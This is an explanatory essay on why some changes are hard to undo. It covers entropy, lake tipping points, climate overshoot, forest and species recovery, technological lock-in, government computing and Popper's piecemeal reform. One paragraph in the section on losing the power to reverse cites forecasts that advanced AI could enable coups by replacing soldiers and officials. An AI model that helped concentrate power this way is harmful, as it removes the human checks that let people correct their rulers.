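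The awnings are a case of recovery without restoration, which can also happen in nature. Eckerström Liedholm considers a parasite whose extinction at first improves the lives of its hosts. If another parasite takes its place, the improvement disappears, although the extinct species has not come back. He warns against assuming that the original state is the best one to aim for, because a third state may be better than both the original and the new one. People need to be able to reach a state at least as good as the original. He guesses that this ability goes along with how easy the system is to change in general, but calls the guess mainly conjecture.

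His proposal for measuring the physical difference between two worlds is less convincing. He suggests treating every variable in the world as an axis and taking the straight-line distance between the two worlds, because he thinks choosing only some variables would be more arbitrary. But swapping water molecules, as in the bucket example, would then add to the distance even if nobody cares about the swap. The distance also depends on the units. Recording a lake's depth in centimetres instead of metres makes any difference in depth count as a hundred times as large.

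Compensation leaves the original loss in place and gives the people who suffered it something else. In a 1987 case from Alaska, the US Supreme Court refused to presume that environmental harm is irreparable, but said that money can seldom make up for it adequately. Sunstein notes that the Court did not explain why. Even adequate compensation does not remove the reversal loss. If a council pays a farmer 50,000 for flooded land that was worth 50,000 to her, she is no worse off, but the town has 50,000 less. The council should count that loss once, either as her land or as its payment.

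### Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique

Whether money can ever make up for a loss depends partly on what people mean by calling it irreversible. One of the two conceptions Sunstein distinguishes comes from environmental economics and concerns lost flexibility. In this sense, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money the investor cannot get back. Bonds can be resold, for example, but a firm cannot recover what it spent on advertising. By spending the money, the firm also gives up the chance to wait for news that might have changed its mind. Irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree. If a firm buys office computers for 1,000 and could resell them for 600, 40 percent of the cost is sunk.

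The other conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something unique. People who mourn the loss of a tiger species do not see it as interchangeable with something else of equal monetary value. They may value a wild river for its origins and history, which an artificial watercourse would not share. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that efforts to restore the earlier state may help but not be enough, and that outsiders may never know whether they are enough. A council that wants to estimate what restoration fails to recover therefore has to ask the people who valued what was lost.

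Either kind of loss can occur without the other. A firm that builds an ordinary factory loses flexibility but destroys nothing unique. A council that expected to learn nothing more about an ancient wood would give up no quasi-option value by felling it, but it would still destroy something unique. Sunstein thinks flexibility fits climate change better and uniqueness fits extinction better. In his view, only lost flexibility directly supports paying extra for precaution, while uniqueness affects how people should think about what is at stake.

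The loss of something unique can be larger or smaller, even though uniqueness itself does not look like a matter of degree. Having nine other friends does not partly replace one who is lost. But Sunstein denies that unique things are infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to visit a friend, and they take some precautions to protect their children but not others. The loss of a unique thing may even be welcome. Few people would want the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, back if it were eradicated.

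Like reversibility, uniqueness depends on what people want from a thing, and they often value one thing in several ways. Suppose the residents of a town value an old wood at 100, with 70 for shade and walks that a replanted wood would eventually provide and 30 for its being that particular wood. Then no substitute could supply 30 percent of its value. That share can differ from wood to wood, so how much of a thing's value is irreplaceable is a matter of degree, although whether any of it is irreplaceable is a yes-or-no question.

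The irreplaceable 30 belongs in the reversal loss, along with everything else that nobody restores. Sunstein would probably accept this, since he thinks people who make trade-offs must put at least an implicit price on such things. He would object if the council then forgot what the number stood for. Losing 30 in cash and losing 30 in ancient woodland produce the same total but are different losses, so the council can list the unique losses next to the sum.

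Some residents may be unable to say whether having that particular wood, rather than a similar one, is worth 30 or 300. The council then has a range for the reversal loss instead of a single figure. If the same choice is best at both ends, the council does not need to narrow the range. If building is better at 30 and waiting is better at 300, it will have to debate how much that particular wood is worth.

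## Why large physical and ecological changes are harder to undo

The argument for waiting depends on the reversal loss growing faster than the benefit as a change gets larger. In the physical world, this could happen because large changes disperse more energy and matter, are more likely to push a system past a threshold, or can destroy whatever would have repaired the damage. Dispersal gives this premise little support. Thresholds and the loss of the source of repair support it better, although the size of a change doesn't determine whether either will matter.

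### Entropy and the odds of a reversal

Suppose a partition holds ten gas molecules in the left half of a box, and someone removes the partition. Soon each molecule is equally likely to be in either half. At any random moment after that, the chance that all ten are on the left is about 1 in 1,000. With a hundred molecules, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰. The laws of motion allow all the molecules to return to the left in both cases, but with a hundred molecules nobody will ever see it happen.

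*Fluctuation Theorems* (Sevick, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2007) explains why this long puzzled physicists. The equations that govern molecules work equally well backward, so for every path the molecules can take, another path retraces it. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt asked how such equations could produce a world in which large things change in only one direction. The fluctuation theorems address his question by giving the exact odds of change in one direction relative to the other. According to *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (2025), Denis Evans and Debra Searles proposed the first such theorem for dissipation in general in 1994, while simulating fluids under shear.

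A later version, by Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, compares a process with the same process run backward. In his example, a piston compresses a gas at a steady speed, and in the reversed process it draws back at the same speed. The gas starts each process in equilibrium and can exchange heat with surroundings at a constant temperature. The theorem is

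*P*(σ) ÷ *P*ᵣ(−σ) = e^σ.

Here *P*(σ) is the probability that the forward process produces an amount of entropy σ, and *P*ᵣ(−σ) is the probability that the reversed process consumes the same amount. Entropy is measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, which relates the energy of single molecules to temperature. If σ is 1, the forward process is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse. If σ is 10, it is about 22,000 times as likely, and if σ is 100, about 10⁴³ times.

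Larger changes are harder to reverse because σ grows in proportion to the size of the system and to how long the process runs. Two identical boxes of gas produce twice the entropy of one, which squares the odds against reversal, so 22,000 to one becomes nearly 500 million to one. A small apple that falls a metre to the floor turns about one joule of energy into heat. At room temperature, σ is then about 2.4 × 10²⁰, and the odds against the floor's heat lifting the apple back up have about 10²⁰ digits.

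In a small enough system, though, people can observe reversals. Wang, Sevick and colleagues (2002), in *Experimental demonstration of violations of the second law of thermodynamics*, followed a single latex bead in water. Physics Today's *The Unusual Thermodynamics of Microscopic Systems* (2002) describes the set-up. The bead was about six thousandths of a millimetre wide, and a focused laser beam pulled it toward the beam's centre like a weak spring. In each of 540 runs, the team moved the vessel of water very slowly, which dragged the bead away from the centre, and recorded the bead's position a hundred times a second for ten seconds.

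Moving the vessel against the pull of the laser should take work. In the first moments of a run, however, energy flowed the wrong way almost as often as the right way, with heat from the water doing the work instead. These reversals became rarer over the next three seconds, though the team still saw occasional ones after two seconds. Their frequency matched the theorem within statistical error. The second law also holds as a statement about averages, and Sevick and colleagues show that the average entropy production over many runs is never negative, even though the paper's title suggests that the bead broke a law of physics.

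The entropy a change produces also depends on how quickly people make it. In another experiment that Physics Today describes, Carlos Bustamante's team in California used beads to pull open a folded RNA molecule and then let it refold. When they increased the force slowly, the round trip took no detectable net work. When they increased it seven to ten times as fast, the round trip generally did take net work. The molecule started and finished in the same state each time, so a slow change can be more reversible than a fast one of the same size.

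These odds apply only to reversals that nobody brings about on purpose. Lifting the apple back onto the table takes one joule of work, and lifting ten apples takes ten joules. In general, the least work that can undo a process at a given temperature is proportional to the entropy the process produced. Real repairs take more than this minimum because people and machines also waste energy. But doubling a change doubles the minimum, so as far as entropy goes, the reversal loss rises only in proportion to the change. This supports the premise that undoing a change always involves some loss, but it doesn't show that the loss is disproportionately greater for large changes.

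Entropy is also a poor measure of what people stand to lose, as the comparison of a boiled kettle with a burnt letter showed. Crooks counts the heat that goes into the surroundings and the change in how much information is needed to describe the exact state of the molecules, and neither depends on whether anyone would miss what was there before.

### Thresholds

Many natural systems undo small changes without help. If a little sewage runs into a clear lake, the water usually clears again, but a larger spill may leave it murky for decades. A short equation shows how both can be true of the same lake:

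d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *x* − *x*³.

Here *x* is the state of the lake on an arbitrary scale, where −1 is clear and +1 is murky, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast that state is changing. The number *a* stands for outside conditions, such as the supply of nutrients from farms, and a higher *a* favours murky water. The zero point of *a* is also arbitrary, so *a* = 0 doesn't mean that no nutrients are coming in.

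When *a* is 0, the lake can stay at −1 or +1, because the right-hand side is zero at both. It is also zero at 0, but any slight disturbance there moves the lake away. Suppose a spill pushes the lake from −1 to −0.2. The right-hand side is then −0.2 + 0.008, or about −0.19, so *x* falls and the lake returns to clear. If the spill pushes it to +0.1 instead, the right-hand side is about +0.1, so *x* rises and the lake ends up at +1. The table gives the time each push takes to wear off, in the equation's units.

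| Size of the push | State just after it | Time to get back to −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 5.3 |
| 1.1 | +0.1 | Never, without help |

As the push grows, the reversal loss at first rises smoothly, because the lake stays murky for longer. The loss jumps when the push exceeds 1, because the lake will no longer recover unless someone intervenes.

The lake can also tip without any push. As *a* rises slowly from 0, the clear state shifts from −1 to about −0.58, which looks like a modest decline in the water. When *a* passes about 0.385, the clear state disappears and *x* climbs to about +1.15. The lake then shows hysteresis, meaning that it doesn't return along the same path. Bringing *a* back to 0.38 or even to 0 doesn't restore the clear water, because the murky state is stable there too. The lake clears only after *a* falls below about −0.385.

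Shallow lakes seem to be hard to clear once they have turned murky. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001) that water plants keep a lake clear by taking up nutrients, holding down the sediment and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. The plants need light, so they die if the water becomes too murky. Fish then eat the unprotected grazers, and other fish stir up the mud as they look for food. Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, lost most of its plants in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus built up. The plants did not return until the 1990s, after the phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared.

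In the worst case, a lake stays murky even if nutrient pollution stops completely. Scheffer and colleagues model a lake that recycles nutrients from its own sediment. If the recycling is strong enough, the lake would clear only if the nutrient supply fell below zero, which is impossible.

Hysteresis doesn't always make a reversal expensive, because people can sometimes change the lake's state directly instead of changing the conditions around it. In experiments on whole lakes, a large but temporary cut in the number of fish brought clear water back for good, as long as nutrient levels were not too high. The equation behaves the same way. When *a* is 0, a push from +1 to just below 0 sends the lake back to clear. When *a* is 0.5, the lake turns murky again after the same push because it has no stable clear state. A council that knows it can remove fish faces a much smaller reversal loss than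 one that knows only about cutting phosphorus.

The size of a push is also a poor guide to its effect. When *a* is 0, the clear lake can absorb any push smaller than 1. When *a* is 0.3, the clear state is at about −0.79 and the tipping point at about −0.34, so a push of 0.5 is enough to tip it. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) point out that a tiny change in conditions can cause a sudden, dramatic change in nature if the system is already near a threshold. In 1947 a hurricane wiped out the water plants in Lake Apopka, Florida, and probably set off the collapse of its water quality. Changes in the surrounding farmland had already been making the lake more vulnerable, with little outward sign.

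Not every ecosystem has such thresholds. Deep lakes may respond smoothly to nutrients, and Scheffer and colleagues warn that a sudden shift doesn't prove that a system has two stable states. The system may respond steeply to a gradual change, in which case reversing the change would reverse the shift. They consider the evidence strongest where researchers have seen repeated shifts in both directions, identified the processes that maintain each state, and shown with a model that those processes could account for the data.

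If nobody knows where a threshold is, the expected loss can rise smoothly even though the actual loss will jump. Suppose a lake will turn murky at some yearly load of phosphorus between 0 and 10 tonnes, with every value equally likely, and that murky water would cost the town 1,000. Each extra tonne adds 100 to the expected loss, so the expected loss from six tonnes is twice that from three. The expected loss grows faster than the load only where each further tonne is more likely than the one before to cross the threshold, as when the town council believes the threshold is probably near eight tonnes. After the lake has turned murky, another tonne does little further harm, so the council has much less reason to be careful than it had when approaching the threshold.

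### How far past a threshold, and for how long

Crossing a threshold isn't always fatal, because a system takes time to tip. If conditions improve soon enough, it may return to where it started. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how soon is soon enough. When conditions change slowly, the system avoids tipping if, approximately,

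*d* × *R* × *t*² ≤ 16.

*R* is the furthest that conditions go past the threshold, *t* is how long they stay past it, and *d* depends on how fast the system responds near the threshold. For the lake equation, *d* is about 6.9, so *R* × *t*² must be no more than about 2.3. If *a* exceeds its threshold by at most 0.01, it can stay there for about 15 units of time. If it exceeds the threshold by 0.04, it can stay there for only half as long. A slow system has a smaller *d* and can stay past the threshold for longer.

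They tested the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the rains stop permanently if the land reflects too much sunlight. The model's threshold is about 53 percent of incoming sunlight reflected, compared with 47 percent today. When they raised the figure to two percentage points above the threshold and brought it back after 11 units of model time, the humidity dipped and recovered. When they raised it to three points above for about 13 units, the monsoon shut down. Random disturbances make the boundary between recovery and shutdown less sharp, and can tip a system that never reaches its threshold.

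Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, found that the inverse-square law also overestimates the safe time for large excursions. Doubling the excess cuts the safe time by about 30 percent when the excess is small, but can cut it by up to half when the excess is large.

The question matters for climate policy because governments may miss the Paris Agreement's limit of 1.5 °C of warming and try to return to it later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Climate scientists call this an overshoot. In *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024) estimated the danger for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. They represented each with an equation of the same general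 kind as the lake's, linked the four, and ran the model many times with different thresholds and response times.

If governments kept their 2020 policies until 2100 and only then brought warming back to 1.5 °C, warming would peak at about 3.3 °C and the risk of tipping by 2300 would be 45 percent (range 23 to 71 percent). If warming exceeded 1.5 °C by more than 0.1 °C but fell back below 1.5 °C by 2100, the risk would be 10 percent or less. Each additional 0.1 °C of peak warming would add 1 to 1.5 percentage points to the risk for peaks below 2 °C, and more than 3 points for peaks above about 2.5 °C. Over that range, the expected loss rises faster than warming, as the argument for waiting requires.

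The duration of warming matters as much as the temperature, especially for the ice sheets, which take at least 500 years to tip. In the model, they rarely tipped by 2300, but holding warming at 1.5 °C for tens of thousands of years, with no overshoot, brought the overall risk of tipping above 50 percent. A small change left in place can therefore be more dangerous than a larger one that people quickly reverse.

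These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. Möller and colleagues built the thresholds into it, partly because most detailed climate models do not yet simulate the ice sheets well enough to show whether they would tip. The four systems also affect one another. A collapse of the Atlantic current, for example, would cool Greenland and might preserve its ice. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the inverse-square law to some pairs of linked systems, as a first approximation.

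Overshooting a temperature target is safe only if people can bring temperatures back down in time. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can count on this. They took a plan in which the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the air around the middle of the century and warming most likely peaks near 1.5 °C, and ran a simple climate model 2,237 times to cover the uncertainty about how the planet would respond. In the middle half of the runs, returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 required removing between zero and 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Removing 400 billion tonnes would mean removing about 10 billion tonnes a year after 2060, while current methods other than planting forests remove about 2 million tonnes a year.

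Even a very large change can be mostly reversible. According to *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions*, model experiments suggest that removing carbon dioxide would largely reverse many aspects of climate change if warming had not crossed certain thresholds, though permafrost and the deep ocean would respond slowly. Schleussner and colleagues find that lowering temperatures after a peak, rather than holding them steady, would reduce long-term risks such as sea-level rise. Even so, regional climates would differ for centuries from those of a world that had avoided the overshoot, particularly in the far north.

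Even if warming is later reversed, some species may die out first, and cooling won't bring them back. Meyer, Bentley and colleagues (2022), in *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways*, studied more than 30,000 species in a scenario where warming temporarily passes 2 °C. Dangerous temperatures reached the species suddenly and receded only gradually.

### Losing the source of repair

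A clearing in a wood regrows from seeds dropped by the trees around it, so a larger clearing takes longer to recover. If new trees spread inward from the edge at ten metres a year and each takes sixty years to mature, then in a round clearing 100 metres wide, a seed reaches a given spot in less than two years on average, and a mature tree stands there after about 62 years. That average rises to about 77 years in a clearing one kilometre wide and about 227 years in one ten kilometres wide.

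The widest of these clearings has a hundred times the area of the middle one, but it causes the loss of nearly three hundred times as many hectare-years of woodland. The benefit of the timber probably grows only in proportion to the area. So here the reversal loss rises faster than the benefit, and it rises smoothly, because seeds have further to travel as the clearing gets wider.

The extra loss comes from the distance to the nearest surviving trees. A hundred separate clearings, each a kilometre wide, remove as much woodland as one clearing ten kilometres wide. If the woodland left between them can reseed them all, the average spot is without a mature tree for 77 years, compared with 227 in the single large clearing. If saplings are available, people can also plant them, at roughly the same cost per hectare in a large clearing as in a small one. The loss then grows more nearly in proportion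 to the area.

However, seeds alone are not always enough for a forest to recover. Trees in a cloud forest collect water from the clouds, and Scheffer and colleagues note that felling them can leave the ground too dry for the forest to grow back. In the drier parts of central Chile, seedlings may need the shade of adult trees to survive, so a lost wood may return only after a rare run of wet years with few grazing animals. In such places, felling the trees also removes some of what the forest needs to recover.

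Coral reefs in the Caribbean show that the scale of damage may matter much less than the survival of whatever repairs it. A hurricane in 1981 badly damaged the reefs, but sea urchins kept grazing the algae on the bare patches, and the coral recolonised them. A disease then killed most of the urchins. It did far less visible damage to the coral than the hurricane had, but fishing had already made other grazers scarce, so algae overgrew the reefs and stopped young coral from settling. Ecologists expect that shift to be hard to reverse.

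A species that dies out in one valley can return if it survives in the next. If it dies out everywhere, it can't return, however long we wait. At that point the reversal loss jumps, even if the change affected only a tiny area. Draining a single spring could wipe out a snail that lives nowhere else, while felling a thousand hectares of a birch that grows across a continent would leave plenty of birches to supply seed. The reversal loss depends on how much of the source population a change destroys, which may have little to do with the size of the area it alters.

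People can sometimes keep what they would need to restore a species somewhere other than where it grows. If a botanic garden holds healthy seed from a rare tree, people can replant after the last wild stand is felled, though they must pay for the work and regrowth takes decades. If nobody has kept any seed, the tree is lost for good. Stored seed may be less varied than the wild trees were, and the garden can't preserve everything that lived in the wood. But a council can reduce the risk of losing the tree permanently by arranging for the garden to collect seed before deciding about the wood.

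## Why large social changes are harder to undo

Whether anyone can undo a new law, standard or computer system depends mostly on how other people respond to it, unlike the clearing of a murky lake, which depends mostly on nutrients, plants and fish. People hear about the change, make plans around it and sometimes lose the means of removing it. As a change reaches more people, these responses usually raise the reversal loss, but the loss doesn't always grow faster than the benefit.

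### Spread and adaptation

Suppose a man wrongly tells a neighbour that the town's bakery is about to close. If he notices his mistake at once, he can correct it with one sentence. But if everyone who hears the rumour tells two new people the next day, 63 people will have heard it after five days and 2,047 after ten. All of them need to hear the correction, and nobody knows who they all are.

A correction can spread in the same way, but people may find it duller than the rumour. If they are half as likely to pass it on, each person who hears it tells one other the next day, on average, instead of two, and after ten days it has reached about eleven people. A false newspaper report may be easier to correct, even though thousands of people read it, because the next issue will reach most of them. True information is harder to take back. A council that accidentally publishes a resident's medical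 records can't issue a correction, because the records are accurate, and it can't make readers forget them.

People also act on what they hear. If the bakery's customers go elsewhere and its flour supplier stops giving it credit, the bakery may close after all, and correcting the rumour won't reopen it.

When people adapt to an arrangement, their adaptation can protect it even if it does more harm than good. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and the lack of competition adds 1,000 a year to what each licence earns. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent licence is then worth about 20,000. The first drivers get a windfall. Later drivers pay 20,000 for a licence and earn only a normal return on their money. If the city lifts the limit, they lose 20,000 without having had the windfall, so they have good reason to fight for the limit even though passengers are paying too much.

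Buying out fifty licences would cost the city 1 million and buying out 5,000 would cost 100 million, so compensation rises in proportion to the number of licences. Opposition may rise faster, because 5,000 drivers and their families might swing a city election that fifty drivers couldn't. If the city announces that the limit will end in twenty years, each driver loses about 7,500 instead of 20,000, because a licence is still worth about 12,500. But passengers then pay the higher fares for another twenty years.

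The philosopher Karl Popper thought ambitious reforms were especially prone to this kind of defence. In a 1940 lecture, he warned that people become dogmatically attached to a plan for which they have made many sacrifices, and that powerful interests come to depend on its success. *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints the lecture for programmers who want to rewrite a system from scratch.

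### Increasing returns

People may also stay with an arrangement because everyone else uses it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete for users, who arrive one at a time in random order. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

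Suppose a personal preference is worth 10 and each existing adopter adds 0.1. Someone who prefers A will still choose B if

0.1 × (adopters of B − adopters of A) > 10,

which means that B has a lead of more than 100. From then on every newcomer chooses B, whatever they prefer, and the lead keeps growing. If the two kinds of user are equally common, chance decides which technology wins, and one of them pulls far enough ahead after about 10,000 adoptions on average.

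Now suppose that B has 1,000 users and A has none, and that all the users come to prefer A by 10. They would each gain 10 by moving together, but anyone who moved alone would lose 100 from the smaller network and be 90 worse off. If B had only 50 users, its network would be worth only 5 to each of them, so they would switch to A without waiting for the others. In this model, a widely adopted standard is harder to leave than a small one, even if the two are otherwise identical.

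Pearson (2016), in slides on energy systems, lists Arthur's sources of increasing returns, including economies of scale, learning and networks, and adds that a system can stay locked in after the conditions that produced it have gone. The petrol car is a common example. Mereconomics' *breaking away from existing technological trajectories* (2016) quotes a 1994 account by Schot and colleagues, in which petrol looked less promising than steam or electricity in 1895 but took the lead through a series of circumstances and became unassailable. A prevailing technology also gains from years of small improvements, from users who understand it well and from other technologies built to work with it. But Schot and colleagues end their summary of the car's history with "so the story goes", and there is reason to be cautious about that history.

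The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that costly lock-in is much rarer than such stories suggest. If 1,000 users would each gain 10 by moving to A, the total gain is 10,000, and whoever owns A can try to capture some of it by organising the move. Paying users to switch one by one would cost about 20,000 if each user looked only at how many others had already moved. A promise to compensate anyone left stranded could cost almost nothing, because if everyone trusted it and moved, nobody would be stranded.

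In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned the best-known case, the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly shut out a faster layout designed by August Dvorak. They found that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was weak and that some of it came from Dvorak himself. A more careful test for the US government in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining typists. If no better keyboard was available, typists lost little by staying with QWERTY.

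Their reply works best for products that somebody owns. Nobody owns a language, a custom or the rule about which side of the road to drive on, so nobody can profit from moving everyone to a better one. A government can sometimes organise the move, but it has to persuade or compel people who are used to the old arrangement.

How long people keep an investment depends on more than its size. Seto (2016) argues that fossil fuels are particularly prone to lock-in because power stations and pipelines cost a great deal, last for decades and are tied to institutions and habits. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, disputes the claim that no country would abandon a fossil-fuel system worth at least $20 trillion. It points out that businesses often close factories or scrap equipment long before they wear out. Money already spent on a power station is gone whether or not the station runs, so its owner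 has reason to run it only while it earns more than it costs to operate. The owner may still lobby against a policy that would make the station unprofitable to run sooner.

### Inflexible technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. Early on, people could change a technology's course easily, but they don't know enough about the harm it will do to justify intervening. By the time they can see the harm, intervening is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, much of which is about why some technologies are much harder to correct than others.

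Collingridge looked for large units, long lead times, high capital cost and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These features can make a technology cheaper to run if all goes well, but they make mistakes slow to discover and expensive to fix.

Suppose a region expects to need ten units of electricity. It can build one large plant over ten years for 100, or ten small plants, one a year, for 12 each. If the forecast is right, the large plant saves 20. But suppose the region learns after three years that it needs only three units. If it chose small plants, it has spent 36 and can stop building, because it already has all the electricity it needs. If it chose the large plant, it has spent 30 and has no electricity. The cheapest option is then to abandon the site and build three small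 plants, which brings the total to 66 and takes another three years.

Sometimes no one ever notices the mistake. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which planners who fear a shortage forecast high demand and build enough to meet it. Consumers then use the extra supply, so the forecast appears to have been right. Genus and Stirling say this can make expanding a centralised electricity system look less risky than investing in small plants or in efficiency.

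The computerisation of British social security was a test of these ideas outside heavy engineering. Ministers announced the programme, known as the Operational Strategy, in 1982. The parliamentary record (Hansard, 6 February 1991) shows that it covered 451 local offices and that ministers then expected to complete it that July, nine years after the announcement. Poor planning in general does not explain what happened. In 1984 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that only the social security department, out of four it looked at, had begun full strategic planning with strong involvement from senior managers.

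As the department put its plans into practice, a seven-month strike at its Newcastle centre cost more than £150 million. Willcocks and Mason (1987) studied the strike in *Computerising* and concluded that when planners fail to understand what new technology will mean for staff, the failure becomes apparent during implementation. By then a department has bought equipment and made commitments. Ministers nevertheless decided to go faster, and told Parliament in December 1988 that they would finish the main local-office work nine months early (Hansard). A faster schedule leaves less time to learn from the first offices before equipping the rest.

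A minister told Parliament on 25 January 1989 that the original plan had an estimated cost of £856 million and expected net savings of £1,379 million, in 1987–88 prices (Hansard). The estimated cost had reached about £1.8 billion by July 1990 and £2.64 billion by October 1993, according to later Hansard reports. These figures may not all use the same prices, and the later ones cover costs up to 1999. The department had spent £1.55 billion of the £2.64 billion by spring 1993.

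The programme overspent, but whether it was a mistake is less clear. Kelsey (1994), in *2.6bn pounds DSS computer 'failure'*, reported that independent researchers thought the programme was unlikely to make its intended savings. They blamed politicians who did not understand the technology and managers who excluded staff and relied on consultants. The department attributed part of the cost increase to inflation and to fundamental changes in the benefits. It claimed savings of more than £3 billion, but its spokeswoman could not give details.

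Even a minister who regretted the programme might have been right to keep it. According to Hansard, the department forecast in July 1991 that the system would cost £99 million to run in 1993–94 and leave a net saving of £149 million, implying gross savings of nearly £250 million. If that was roughly right, scrapping the system would have lost those savings without recovering what the department had already spent. It is best to live with such a mistake, as with a dam that costs too much to remove, and the overspending becomes part of the reversal loss.

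In *Can Government Information-Systems Be Inflexible Technology*, Collingridge and Margetts (1994) concluded that large government computing projects can be inflexible in Collingridge's sense, but not because of anything inherent in computers. They argued, with examples from public and private organisations, that more flexible alternatives always exist. A department that equips a few offices at a time, with systems it can replace separately, may pay more for each office but lose less if it reverses the change.

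### Losing the power to reverse

Computerisation can also remove the skills needed to reverse it. Margetts (1996), in *Computerisation in American and British central government 1975-95*, observed that information systems had replaced some functions of government organisations, and expected past computing decisions to determine which paths later policy could take. If the clerks who knew how to work out benefits by hand have retired and only outside consultants understand the software, a department may be unable to go back to paper even if it decides it should.

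A change can do the same to a whole political system. Suppose a new government introduces a tax that does harm worth 10 a year, and repealing it would cost 15. If voters remove the government after four years and its successor repeals the tax, the loss is 55. If the government also abolishes elections and stays in power for fifty years, the loss is 500, because nobody who wants to repeal the tax has the power to.

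Lock-in can therefore mean that leaving a state is too expensive, as with Arthur's technologies, or that it is impossible. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), had the second kind in mind when he counted a dystopia from which humanity could never recover as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), was concerned with events that would make a single set of values last for an extremely long time. One of his historical cases shows that attempts to lock in values can fail. The Qin dynasty in China tried to stamp out rival schools of thought in the third century BC, but it fell within about fifteen years. Its successors, the Han, took up Confucianism, which shaped Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years.

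Rulers have found it hard to make their power permanent partly because they depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the jobs of soldiers and officials. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect very rapid technological progress to force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and they include AI-enabled autocracy among its dangers. These are forecasts, and no government has yet replaced its army and civil service with AI.

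Whether a society can reverse a change depends more on what the change removes than on how much it alters. A country could rebuild all its railways and leave its courts, press and elections intact, so voters could still punish the government if the project went badly. But a single sentence in a constitution could take that power from voters by abolishing elections. Reorganising a whole state is still riskier than most changes of its size, because it puts all the institutions that might correct a mistake under the control of the same people at the same time.

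### Finding the part that did the harm

Popper's main objection to sweeping reform was that people can't learn enough from it. Suppose a council changes the school day, the bus timetable and the school meals in the same September, and attendance then falls by 5 percent. Perhaps the new hours caused the whole fall, or perhaps they raised attendance by 3 percent while the new meals raised it by 2 and the new bus timetable lowered it by 10. The council can't tell from the attendance figures which explanation is right, because both give the same total.

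This uncertainty adds to the reversal loss. Suppose a government makes ten reforms at once, of which nine do good worth 2 each and one does harm worth 30, for a net harm of 12. If the government knew which reform was harmful, it could withdraw that one and keep benefits worth 18. If it doesn't know, it can withdraw all ten and lose those benefits too, or suspend the reforms one at a time for a year each. Finding the harmful one this way would take five or six years on average, and most of the harm would continue in the meantime.

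In the lecture that leontrolski reprinted, Popper concluded that reformers learn most by changing one institution at a time. He later advised them, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, to avoid reforms so broad and complex that they could not tell causes from effects. He called his method piecemeal social engineering, in contrast to Utopian social engineering, which tries to rebuild a society from a blueprint. The Utopian reformer also loses evidence that would expose mistakes, because rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time. The people in charge must therefore ignore most complaints, and they will ignore justified ones too.

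What Popper calls a piecemeal reform can be large. His examples include health insurance and educational reform, which may affect everyone in a country. He also criticised Utopians for assuming that even a modest social experiment would have to remake the whole structure of a small society. His argument is about how many things change together. Economists have a fair chance of finding out what a national sugar tax did, even though it reaches millions of people, if little else changes that year. But if a village replaces its school, its shop and its system of land ownership in one summer and half the families leave, the villagers may never know which change was responsible.

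In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher Alexander (2024) accepts part of Popper's case but finds a gap in his argument that nobody can have the knowledge needed to plan a whole society. Popper reasoned that nobody had enough experience of such planning, but that might only show that people should try it and learn. Alexander thinks the Soviet Union did try, repeatedly, and that its failures support Popper's conclusion. Soviet planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make each year. If the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, the workshops still had to make all 1,000.

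Alexander mainly objects that Popper offers a false choice between fixing one problem and reconstructing everything. Some problems are so intertwined that solving one makes another better or worse, and Alexander thinks reformers should then treat the whole set together. He compares society to a walker in hilly country, where height stands for how well things are going. A walker who only steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a much higher one across the valley, because reaching it means going down first. Alexander cites Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War as broad programmes that did not try to plan every detail.

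The charge of a false choice is only partly fair. Popper accepted that an engineer can design a whole factory at once, because earlier trial and error has taught him how the parts behave. By the same reasoning, a government could combine reforms if it already understood each one well. Alexander is right, though, that a reformer who insists on an immediate improvement at every step will miss some better arrangements.

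Alexander's argument does not solve the problem of tracing mistakes, and may make it worse. A government that expects things to get worse before they improve will not treat a decline as a sign of error. Unless it says in advance how bad things should get and how long they should take to improve, it could explain away its failures indefinitely. The two celebrated programmes are also weak evidence of how often such changes succeed, since he picked them as examples of what he recommends.

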